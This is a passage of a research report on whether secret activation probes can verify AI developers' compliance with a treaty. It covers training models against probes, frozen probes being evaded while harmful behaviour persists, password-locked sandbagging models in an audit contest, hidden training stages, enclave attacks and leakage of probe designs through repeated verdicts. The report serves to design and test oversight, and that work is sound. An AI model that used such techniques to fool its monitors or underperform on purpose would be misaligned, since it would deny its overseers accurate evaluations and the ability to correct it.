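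It describes three levels of access. Evaluators could test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, without seeing any training data. They could inspect the data itself, including the tasks and reward signals used in reinforcement learning. Or they could review a log of what went wrong during training and how the developer responded. The log is the most relevant to probes. Apollo Research says that if a developer repeatedly sees worrying reasoning and responds by training the model on nicer-looking examples, the result eventually becomes hard to distinguish from training against the reasoning directly. A developer could do the same with a published probe without ever including the probe's score in the reward.

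Such reviews can run alongside the training, so unlike probes trained after submission, they need not delay a release. They would also sometimes catch a developer that had trained against its own stand-in for a secret probe, so inspectors could use them even if they kept their probes confidential.

One objection that people who favour secrecy can raise is that a ban on training against a probe wouldn't stop developers from selecting a model that happens to pass it. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and published only the strongest. Suppose each version of a forbidden model has an independent 10% chance of passing a published probe. With 27 versions, a developer would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that passes, and could submit it without having trained against the probe. To prevent this,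 the treaty would have to forbid developers from running the probe at all during development, which is much harder to police once everyone has a copy.

A ban would also stop honest developers from using the published probes to make their models more truthful. Cundy and Gleave found that this can work if the detector is good enough. An exemption for honest developers would be hard to write, because their training code might look the same as a dishonest developer's. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this indirect pressure is acceptable.

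Inspections also put the developer's own secrets at risk. Apollo Research acknowledges that a deep inspection needs access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. Large datasets are fairly easy to protect, since evaluators can work on the developer's machines with a limit on how much data leaves them. An algorithm that someone can explain in two sentences is much harder to protect. The usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement, which would offer little protection between rival states. Evaluators could instead send instructions for an AI system to scan the data and get back only scores, but a dishonest developer could leave incriminating files out of the scan.

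The hardest problem is showing that the records are complete. Apollo Research assumes that the developer hands over real records. A dishonest developer could keep accurate records of the main training, then train against the probe in a short, unrecorded final stage. If that stage used 65,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it would process about 33 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 460,000 times as many. Inspectors who checked only total computing use would never notice the extra stage. They would need records that account for every change to the weights up to the moment of commitment, and a way to test those records by rerunning parts of the training. Proposals such as OVIG aim at such checks, but no inspectorate has tried one on a developer determined to deceive it.

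## Whether newly trained probes still detect what older probes miss

Training a new probe after the developer has submitted its weights helps only if a probe can still detect the violation from the model's activations. Suppose a developer trains a model until a known probe stops raising alarms, but the forbidden behaviour survives. The training may have changed the activations just enough to evade that probe, in which case inspectors can train another one and detect the violation. Or it may have left the violation in a form that no practical probe can detect, in which case a new probe would also fail, no matter how secret its design was or how late inspectors chose it.

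People who want probes trained after submission expect new probes to detect what older ones miss. Others think a developer can prepare for unseen probes, so they expect new probes to miss much of it too, and they can cite the proofs about linear probes and the results in *Neural Chameleons*. If new probes reliably catch what old ones miss, secrecy matters less, because the leak of an old probe does little harm.

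### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, whose researchers were trying to make models safer by training them against probes. They began with two models that readily help with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. At each of up to 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a probe scored every token of the answers. The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce a penalty, which for a single probe is the average over all tokens of

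max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive z means harmful. The penalty is zero once z is −1 or lower, so the training leaves alone any token that is already well on the harmless side. A KL term, like the one in the FAR.AI experiments, kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. They left the frozen probe unchanged. They trained the continuously updated probe further after every step, starting from its current weights. They replaced the retrained probe after every step with a new one fitted from scratch, using the same 1,500 labelled responses but fresh activations from the changed model. They tested each method with a single linear probe and with a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of the 16 does.

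To measure behaviour, they used 40 requests from a collection called ClearHarm and an automated judge that scores each answer from 0, for no useful help, to 1. They also fitted a new linear probe to each finished model and tested it on 500 labelled texts it had not seen:

| Probe used in training | Mistral: harm score | Mistral: AUC of new probe | Llama: harm score | Llama: AUC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
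| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The rows for frozen probes matter most to an inspectorate. Training reduced the probe's penalty to zero, but the models still gave a good deal of harmful help. A new linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless text about as well as before the training.

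The old linear probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless text had moved in the same direction, past the probe's fixed boundary, though the two groups stayed apart from each other. Suppose harmful texts originally scored 2 on average and harmless ones −2, and training lowered both by 4. The average harmful text would now score −2 and would no longer be flagged at a threshold of 0, but a threshold of −4 would work as well as the old one did. In a case like this, inspectors could keep the old probe and reset its threshold using innocent responses from the submitted model. Resetting the threshold would not always be enough, because when the researchers kept refitting the probe, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training.

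In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, against updated probes. On MASK, the share of answers that stayed consistent with the model's stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes. New linear probes fitted after training with single linear probes and with non-linear sets reached AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99 respectively on lies like those in their own training data, compared with 0.99 before the model was trained. On MASK, they reached 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.73 before training. The training therefore did little to weaken new probes, but they were not much good at detecting the kind of lie MASK measures even before training.

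An earlier, smaller experiment also found that new probes work after training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B to write fewer toxic replies. New probes fitted afterwards reached an AUC of 0.926 when one probe had picked the better reply in each training pair, and 0.992 when ten probes had. But the probes used in training also still worked well, so the new ones had little to recover. The lowest AUC, 0.770, came from a model trained with an ordinary text classifier and no probe. Training without a probe can apparently make a property harder for even a new probe to detect. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and describe their results as noisy.

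### What a cheating developer would do differently

A new probe's AUC measures whether a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless texts from an existing dataset. They should differ even in a well-behaved model, since it has to recognise a harmful request to handle it safely. In the table, the AUC is about the same for models that kept giving harmful help as for models that had almost stopped. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the probe can do what an audit needs, which is to score a violating model's own responses higher than a compliant model's.

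The researchers also wanted the harmful behaviour to disappear, so nothing in the training rewarded the model for keeping it. With updated or retrained probes, the behaviour changed and the information stayed readable. This is encouraging for people who favour late probes, but a cheating developer would reward the forbidden behaviour at the same time, which might change the result. It would also try to defeat probes it had not seen, whereas the harmfulness training penalised activations at only one layer and the new probes could use whichever layer worked best. It also might not give its stand-in probes honest labels. Evasion on that scale might reduce the model's performance, as Bailey and colleagues found in one case.

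Even the improvement in behaviour was easily undone. The Llama model trained with updated non-linear probes had a harm score of 0.09, which rose to 0.83 after further training on 400 harmless conversations. The same further training left the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct at 0.12. A small, innocent-looking update after the audit could therefore restore the forbidden behaviour, which is a strong reason to inspect such updates too.

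### Where the labelled examples come from

Inspectors can label harmful text by reading it. If the norm forbids help with nerve agents, they can write or collect examples, run them through the submitted model and train a probe on the activations, much as these researchers did. Inspectors most need a probe when the violation isn't visible in the text, but labelling is much harder in those cases.

Sandbagging is a good example. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team received the weights but not the password, and had to identify those two models. The blue team had no responses that it knew showed a model's real effort, so it couldn't label the model's own answers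 as real effort or sandbagging.

Instead, it trained probes on the submitted models with true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. These were effectively post-submission probes. Their scores were clearly raised on one of the two underperforming models, Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of task. They missed the other, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues trained probes on examples from a weaker, trusted model that they had instructed to underperform, but those missed Oak too. The rules had forbidden the red team to train against detectors that read activations, so a new probe can miss a violation even when nobody has trained the model to evade probes.

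Taylor and colleagues say that labels are most reliable on material far from the suspicious tasks, such as everyday conversation, but that a probe trained or calibrated there may not work on the tasks that matter. A developer could exploit this by raising the probe's scores on innocent conversation. Inspectors would notice a score of 3 on a weapons test if innocent conversation scored about 0, but not if innocent conversation also scored 3.

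Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief for some purpose. Many existing examples are closer to role-play. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a guard who must tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing a story. A probe trained on such answers might learn to detect fiction rather than deception.

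Smith and colleagues also find problems with the alternatives. Researchers can label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning says so, but they will then mislabel as honest any lie that the model doesn't write about. They can train a model to give wrong answers when it sees a certain cue, but the model may then be reacting automatically, like an opossum playing dead, rather than deceiving strategically. Or they can train a probe on simple lies and hope it works on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but nobody can check without real examples.

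Part of this objection matters less to inspectors than to researchers who worry about a model's intentions. A treaty could forbid models that underperform in tests, whether they do so by reflex or by plan. But the two may produce different activations, so a probe trained on one could still miss the other.

Inspectors who have the weights could make their own examples by training copies of the submitted model to break the norm in several ways. They would know the labels for certain, but only for violations they had thought of. For sandbagging, they could also compare a model's activations before and after training it on a single correct solution. Taylor and colleagues found that such training restored the hidden performance of both guilty models on the task concerned. But an innocent model also improved, by ten percentage points on one science test, so improvement alone doesn't prove that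 a model had been holding back. The method is also hard to apply to violations such as lying, where the model isn't hiding an ability.

### Innocent comparison models

A new probe can also wrongly flag a compliant model. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that probes meant to detect sandbagging largely detected fine-tuning, and that adding matched models that did not sandbag to the probes' training data only partly solved the problem.

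Suppose inspectors train a copy of a model to break the norm and use the original as their compliant example. The copy differs from the original both in breaking the norm and in having had extra training, which leaves its own traces in the activations. A probe that detects only those traces will separate the two models perfectly. But it may also flag any compliant model that has had similar training, and developers fine-tune almost every model they release.

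Inspectors could remove this difference with a matched innocent model, a second copy given the same amount of training, by the same method and on the same prompts, but with acceptable answers. They would need many such pairs from separate training runs, because a probe trained on one pair may learn something peculiar to that pair. They would also need to keep some innocent models out of the probe's training to measure its false-alarm rate.

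If inspectors make the innocent copy from the submitted weights, and the submitted model already breaks the norm, the copy may break it too. Inspectors could ask for an earlier version, but only the developer can supply one, and it might have the same fault. Starting from a different model that inspectors trust would avoid this, but that model would be a worse match for the submitted one.

The texts also need to be matched. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect hostile instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. These probes can score well in the usual tests by tracking how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. The researchers added runs of the same tasks without the attack, and harmless passages that looked like attacks. This removed most of the probes' reliance on those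 cues in applications included in their training. In new applications, the probes still raised fewer false alarms, but how many attacks they detected depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

In the UK contest, the red team gave two of the three innocent models odd habits. One overused double negatives, which set off the deception probes. The other sometimes switched languages, and its probe scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations but normal compared with a larger, more varied set. The third was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. After the first phase, the blue team was more than 90% confident that each of the three was sandbagging, though its mistakes came mostly from reading transcripts and trying different prompts.

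### A blinded contest

A larger contest could settle much of the disagreement. Independent developers would train models, and a referee would secretly tell each developer whether to follow or break a published norm. Every developer would commit to its weights before the inspectors trained any probes. The inspectors would then judge each model without knowing how many developers had been told to break the norm, and the organisers would publish the detection and false-alarm rates.

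The US intelligence research agency IARPA has run competitions, under a programme called TrojAI, to find models with hidden triggers. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), entrants tuned their detectors on poisoned and clean models, then submitted them to a server that scored them on other models. The organisers checked the best detectors against a further set. The training models were labelled, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used rounds with at least 40 labelled training models for each architecture. A cheating state would not give inspectors labelled examples of its own violations. Inspectors training new probes would also have to train them on the models they were judging, whereas TrojAI entrants submitted their detectors before the server ran them on the test models.

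Unlike the UK contest, this one would have to let the guilty developers train against probes. It would also need proof that their models broke the norm. Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained the password. Here, each guilty developer could give the referee a similar sealed demonstration, and the referee could also measure how much general ability the model had lost.

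Inspectors should set the rule for turning probe scores into a verdict before they see any results. In the UK contest, the probes correctly flagged Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough and named Cedar the only model fit to deploy. Without a rule set in advance, a contest would partly measure how much the inspectors trust their probes.

The contest could include the comparison suggested earlier, in which half of the guilty developers would receive an old probe and its concept dataset, and the other half only the norm. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of timing, inspectors would score every model with the old probe, a new probe trained on the old dataset, and a new probe trained on a dataset they wrote after the developers had committed to their weights. If the second probe caught the models that the first missed, refitting would be enough, and an old dataset could leak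 without much harm. If only the third caught them, inspectors would have good reason to keep datasets secret until the weights were fixed. If all three missed them, probes of that kind would not work even with secret datasets written after the weights were fixed.

The contest would need many models. Taylor and colleagues say that ten, counting those from a trial round, were too few to estimate detection rates. If inspectors wrongly accused none of 30 compliant models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 compliant models, again with none wrongly accused. If inspectors caught 32 of 40 guilty models, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 65% and 90%. These figures assume the models are independent, so the organisers would learn much less from 40 models made by two developers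 who used the same trick than from 40 models made by 40 developers.

Volunteers would probably put less effort into evasion than a government with a valuable model to protect. If volunteers beat the inspectors, a government could do at least as well, so a poor result for the inspectors would be stronger evidence than a good one.

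## Whether a probe can run on a developer's weights without being disclosed

Volunteers in a contest could hand their models to the inspectors, but a government would not hand over weights it regards as a strategic asset. If the inspectors instead ran a secret probe on the government's computers, they might reveal the probe to it. The two sides therefore need a way to run the probe on the model without the government copying the probe or the inspectors copying the weights.

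Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. Let M be the model's owner and E the evaluator, and let I_M and I_E be what each of them knows. P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator needs. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

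In a probe audit, P_M contains the weights, the activations and usually the architecture. R_E also contains the activations, which creates the first overlap. The second overlap is less obvious, because P_E contains the concept dataset, the layers and the threshold, and an honest developer has no use for these in themselves. But the developer does need assurance that the inspectors' code only computes a score and doesn't copy the weights, and the usual way to get it is to read the code, including the probe. The inspectors also need assurance that the developer's code doesn't record the probe and that the activations come from the model the developer committed to.

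Neither side is likely to hide less, but each could accept less information than it first asks for. Inspectors only need a score calculated from the activations, and the developer can learn what the inspectors' code is unable to do without learning how it works. If each side received only that, neither would need anything the other wants to hide.

### Where the probe could run

| Where the probe runs | Who could copy the weights | Who could copy the probe |
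|---|---|---|
| The inspectors' machines | The inspectors | Nobody new |
| The developer's machines | Nobody new | The developer |
| A neutral third party's machines | The third party | The third party |
| A secure enclave | Anyone who breaks the enclave | Anyone who breaks the enclave |

Running the probe on the inspectors' machines is simplest, but this hardly ever happens with proprietary models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unprotected frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

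The developer's machines could log the probe. Some companies offer a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may have no way to verify it. Running the probe on a neutral third party's machines would avoid that problem, but the third party would then hold both the probe and the weights, making it an attractive target for spies.

An enclave replaces the third party with a machine. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the machine works and who built it.

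### How an enclave keeps two secrets

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the operating system can't read an enclave's memory, because the processor encrypts it, and outsiders can check which code the enclave loaded. This check relies on attestation, a signed hardware report on the enclave's software.

In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the manufacturer first gives each chip unique secret numbers at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the next layer before starting it. The chip signs these hashes and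 puts them in the report, along with a new public key for messages to this enclave.

Before sending any secrets, the developer and the inspectors each check the report's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and its hashes against those of the software they expect. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. They need a reproducible build to know which hashes to expect, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file. If everything matches, each side encrypts its secret with the enclave's public key and uploads it.

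This protects both sides from the operator but not yet from each other. The developer's model code could send the concept dataset out of the enclave, and the inspectors' code could do the same with the weights. If both programs were public, each side could check that the other's code doesn't do this. But the developer's code contains trade secrets, and the inspectors' code contains parts of the probe.

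Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, such as matrix addition and multiplication, none of which can send data anywhere. Each side then receives the other's redacted code, with the enclave's confirmation that the hidden lines passed the check. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it, and releases only the output they agreed on. A linear probe suits this method because computing w·h + b takes only multiplication and addition. The inspectors could show this formula and hide the values of w, b and the layer number.

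The list of permitted functions limits where data can go, but it doesn't stop a developer from faking the calculation. Using only permitted matrix operations, a developer could load two models, generate the responses with one and give the probe activations from the other. Inspectors could test for this by altering the activations at the probed layer and seeing whether the response changes. They would also need the enclave to check the weights against the developer's commitment and to show that no second model was present.

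### The Gemini test

The test that Trask and colleagues report is the closest anyone has come to a secret audit of a proprietary model. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, supplied private prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve of its AILuminate collection that no model had ever processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, encrypted the prompts and judged the model's responses. PySyft, software from the privacy group OpenMined, managed the exchange. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

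The AILuminate test ran on a virtual machine in Google's cloud, with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and Intel's memory encryption for the main processor. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and they report no measurement of their own. They say legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computation.

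They also admit three weaknesses. First, rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code could not be inspected and was not covered by the list of permitted functions. Second, the source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but each build also uses private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

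Google also owned the model and ran the data centre, so AVERI had to rely partly on Google's honesty to keep its prompts secret from Google. That may be acceptable between organisations that want to cooperate, but it would not be for inspectors who suspected the developer of trying to steal their probe.

The test protected prompts and weights, not activation probes. AVERI's staff read the model's responses, so much more than a verdict left the enclave.

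It was still a clear advance on a pilot that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the same combination of an H100 enclave and PySyft, but with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, standing in for Anthropic's own model. The test data were five rows from a biology dataset. Both the model and the data were public, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real assets. Bucknall and colleagues note that it also showed the evaluator the model's architecture.

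*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype enclave that outputs only one overall result and a signed statement tying it to hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset. Anyone who later uses the model in a similar enclave can check that it is the one that passed. This link between audit and deployment is still hard to provide with cryptographic methods without excessive computation.

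The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors. It processed 1.84 tokens a second on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave itself therefore only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics processors to cost about five times as much as ordinary use, perhaps less.

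To save memory, they also compressed the weights to four bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions on a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Compression would be a bigger problem in a probe audit because it changes the activations, so inspectors would be training their probe on a slightly different model from the one in use.

### What a probe would add

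A benchmark uses only a model's text inputs and outputs, whereas a probe also needs activations from inside the model. Requesting activations from a single layer would reveal to the developer which layer the probe reads. The developer's code would therefore have to make every layer's activations available, and the inspectors' hidden code would select from them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the activations for 10,000 responses of 500 tokens take up about 82 gigabytes per layer, or 6.6 terabytes for all 80 layers. Storing only each response's average activation would reduce the total to about 13 gigabytes, but would rule out probes that weight tokens individually.

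Labels are harder to provide, because inspectors often read a model's responses to decide which ones break the norm, and they couldn't do that in an enclave that releases only a verdict. The labels would have to come from the instructions in the prompts, such as "answer truthfully", or from a language model acting as judge inside the enclave. Inspectors also couldn't look through the misclassified examples, where they might notice that a probe had learned the wrong thing. They could practise on an open model first, but some faults would appear only on the developer's model.

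Large models also need many processors. Llama-3.3-70B is too big for a single 80-gigabyte H100, the kind used in the Gemini test. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 25 of these processors for its weights alone, and the enclave would also have to protect the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of this kind as their next step.

Last, the output must be very small. The activations from one layer could help outsiders reconstruct the model, and they are more than half the model's size. A pass or fail verdict is one bit, while the model's weights are about 1.1 trillion bits, so a single verdict would reveal almost nothing about the weights, even to inspectors who wrote their code to steal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting the output in this way, and adds that the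 enclave could let the inspectors' tests run the model without letting them read individual weights at will.

Even a one-bit result can reveal the answer to an improper question, such as the one about the classified submarine, so the inspected state would want some assurance about the question too. The developer also learns something about the probe from the verdicts, and learns more with each audit.

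A strict limit makes an alarm hard to investigate, since inspectors normally choose each test based on the last result. Baker and colleagues suggest that human inspectors could see limited intermediate results, perhaps while physically isolated from the outside world. An AI system could also investigate inside the enclave and have its memory wiped afterwards, though they don't assume that current systems are reliable enough for this.

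### Trust between rival states

Trask and colleagues say that the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave. A company renting cloud space can usually dismiss that possibility, but in an international audit, a government may be able to give orders to both the operator and the manufacturer.

Baker and colleagues study this situation, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. They assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI developers might all work together against the inspectors. On that assumption, they doubt that the security features of current AI chips would hold. They cite Intel's own figures, which show 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in enclave and related security technologies from Intel and AMD.

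#### Who makes the chips

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and Huawei has or plans its own version of the technology. A hidden back door could expose the probe if the chips come from the inspected state, or the weights if they come from the inspectors' side. Baker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could disclose their designs and both sides could check a random sample of chips against them. They would have to take each sampled chip apart layer by layer and scan it with an electron microscope, which would be slow and expensive because modern chips can have up to 100 layers.

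A probe audit needs only enough secure chips to run one model, perhaps a few dozen, and states could buy and examine those specially. If every chip in a country had to monitor its own use, it could be necessary to replace four million insecure AI chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost about $120 billion.

#### Who signs the attestation

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. A manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to an ordinary computer, which could then pose as an enclave. Inspectors would check the signature, find nothing wrong and upload their concept dataset to a machine that the developer could read. Someone who extracted a genuine chip's key could do much the same. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret behind these keys on one generation of AMD processors.

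Schnabl and colleagues propose running the audit separately on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which result to trust. This makes the verdict more trustworthy but, as they acknowledge, also makes leaks more likely. If an adversary has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, it has a 0.1% chance of being able to falsify all three results, but a 27% chance of being able to read the probe in at least one.

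#### Who holds the building

The operator of an enclave has physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites several published attacks on enclaves, some of which require such access. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for private audits, relies on enclaves but warns that they can leak information through their timing or power use. According to Scher and Thiergart, NVIDIA did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off, so a developer that expected to fail could stop the audit. The agreement would need to specify what happens after an interruption.

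Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that relies less on the chips' own defences. The inspectors would protect the probe by supplying and operating the machines in an inner room. The inspected state would protect the weights by controlling the outer room and everything that left it, including cables, storage devices and radio signals. The state would also supervise the inspectors and might check their screens, so they would have to keep the probe encrypted and never display it.

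Scher and Thiergart also think a data centre both sides trust may be better than an enclave for tests that need access to a model's internals. Writing down in advance everything such a test may do is complicated, and people on site can adapt. For training probes, such a data centre seems the more promising arrangement between rival states, though building one would take longer than renting an enclave.

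### Leaks through people and shared tools

None of this hardware helps if someone who wrote the concept dataset tells the developer what is in it. Suppose each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With five people, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5%, and with 20 it is about 18%. Inspectors could divide the work so that no one knew the whole design, but then fewer people could spot a mistake in it.

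Contractors add to the number of people who could leak the probes. MLCommons obtained the AILuminate prompts from outside suppliers under strict confidentiality terms and did not share them widely even with its own working groups. An inspectorate that needed new examples for every audit might also depend on such suppliers, and a government could try to bribe or recruit their staff. Baker and colleagues accept that guards at a trusted cluster could also be bribed, but note that developers already face this risk in their own data centres.

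Even loyal inspectors can leak a probe through the tools they use. McKenzie and colleagues generated training examples with a language model. If inspectors did the same through a commercial service run by the company they were about to inspect, that company would receive their concept dataset before the audit. It could also receive the probe's source files through a coding assistant that read them. Inspectors would do better to run open models on their own machines.

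The audit software could also contain a flaw that a hostile state discovers first. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code, and that researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. They suggest a much smaller system, built only for verification, that experts might be able to prove mathematically correct. Both sides could inspect its code in public without revealing any particular probe.

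To exploit a stolen probe, a developer would need engineers to train a model against it, and any of them might report the plan. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, by Baker and colleagues' count, and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254. But far fewer people would need to know about a short final round of training, so a whistleblower programme would make theft riskier but could not rule it out.

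### A demonstration that would settle feasibility

A good first demonstration would use an open model too large for one processor, such as Llama-3.3-70B. The organisers would prepare several versions of it, some trained to break a norm. Inspectors would train secret probes on these versions inside the enclave and receive only a pass or fail for each version. Because the original weights are public and the organisers have the altered versions, the inspectors could later repeat the audit openly. Matching verdicts would show that the enclave had run the probes correctly.

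Two teams would then try to break the arrangement. One would play the developer, with full control of the building and knowledge of everything except the probe's secret parts. It would train a stand-in probe before its attack and another afterwards. If the second were no closer to the real probe than the first, the attack would have gained nothing useful. The other team would play dishonest inspectors and try to extract a random number that the organisers had hidden in the weights.

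If both teams failed, the organisers could repeat the test on a proprietary model across many processors. This time, outsiders should be able to reproduce every build, and the developer should have no part in verifying the attestation. The US standards institute NIST is working with OpenMined on confidential AI evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards, so it could be a suitable organiser. Baker and colleagues suggest that NIST could run an international competition to break verification systems, or intelligence agencies could test them.

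For rival states, the agencies' tests would matter most, because the agencies have more money and better access to hardware than academic teams. A successful attack by anyone would show that the system was not ready. But an agency that found a way in might keep it secret for later use, so even many failed attacks would leave some doubt.

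## How much repeated inspection results reveal about the probes

Even a perfectly secure enclave has to release a verdict that depends on the probe. Suppose a developer submits a model that fails, changes one part of its training and fails again, then changes another part and passes. The developer now knows that the last change affected the result, although nobody disclosed the probe. With enough submissions, it might learn almost as much about the probe's design as it would from a stolen copy.

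Organisers of machine-learning contests have the same problem with secret test questions. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged that entrants might be fitting their programs to those tasks.

### Counting what verdicts can reveal

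One pass-or-fail verdict divides the possible probe designs into at most two groups, those that would have passed the model and those that would have failed it. A second verdict can divide each group again, so k verdicts can distinguish at most 2^k designs. This limit holds even if the developer chooses each submission based on earlier verdicts, because k verdicts can come in only 2^k different sequences. A developer would need at least nine verdicts to pick out one of the 480 probes mentioned earlier, and at least 13 to pick out one of the 4,800 combinations of concept, layer and architecture.

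In practice, a developer might need many more than nine verdicts, because nine are enough only if each one splits the remaining designs in half. A developer that expects to pass 95% of the time learns an average of about 0.29 bits per verdict, so it would need about 31 verdicts to learn as much as from nine even splits. But if it has already narrowed the design down to 16 candidates by guessing, four verdicts could be enough. And it doesn't have to identify the probe at all if it finds a model that passes.

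*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same counting argument to show how quickly a test can lose its statistical guarantee. Suppose a violating model chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of passing because the random choice of test prompts favours it. After k pass-or-fail verdicts, the developer could have arrived at any of 2^k models, one for each possible sequence of verdicts. The chance that its final model passes by luck is therefore at most 2^k in a million. This bound is about 0.1% after ten verdicts, but it exceeds 100% after 20, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

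Inspectors can compensate for what repeated verdicts reveal by using more test prompts. Under the error bound that Luck and colleagues use, each extra verdict requires ln 2/(2δ²) more responses to keep the same guarantee, or about 870 if the permitted error δ is two percentage points. That is practical for ten verdicts and perhaps for 50.

### What exact scores give away

Scores reveal far more than verdicts. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 numbers has 4,097 unknowns, the weights w and the constant b. Each known activation h with its exact score z gives the developer one equation:

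w·h + b = z

If none of the equations follows from the others, 4,097 of them determine the probe. If each activation had only two numbers, three scores would be enough. For example, scores of −0.2 at (0, 0), 0.6 at (1, 0) and 0.1 at (0, 1) give b = −0.2 and w = (0.8, 0.3).

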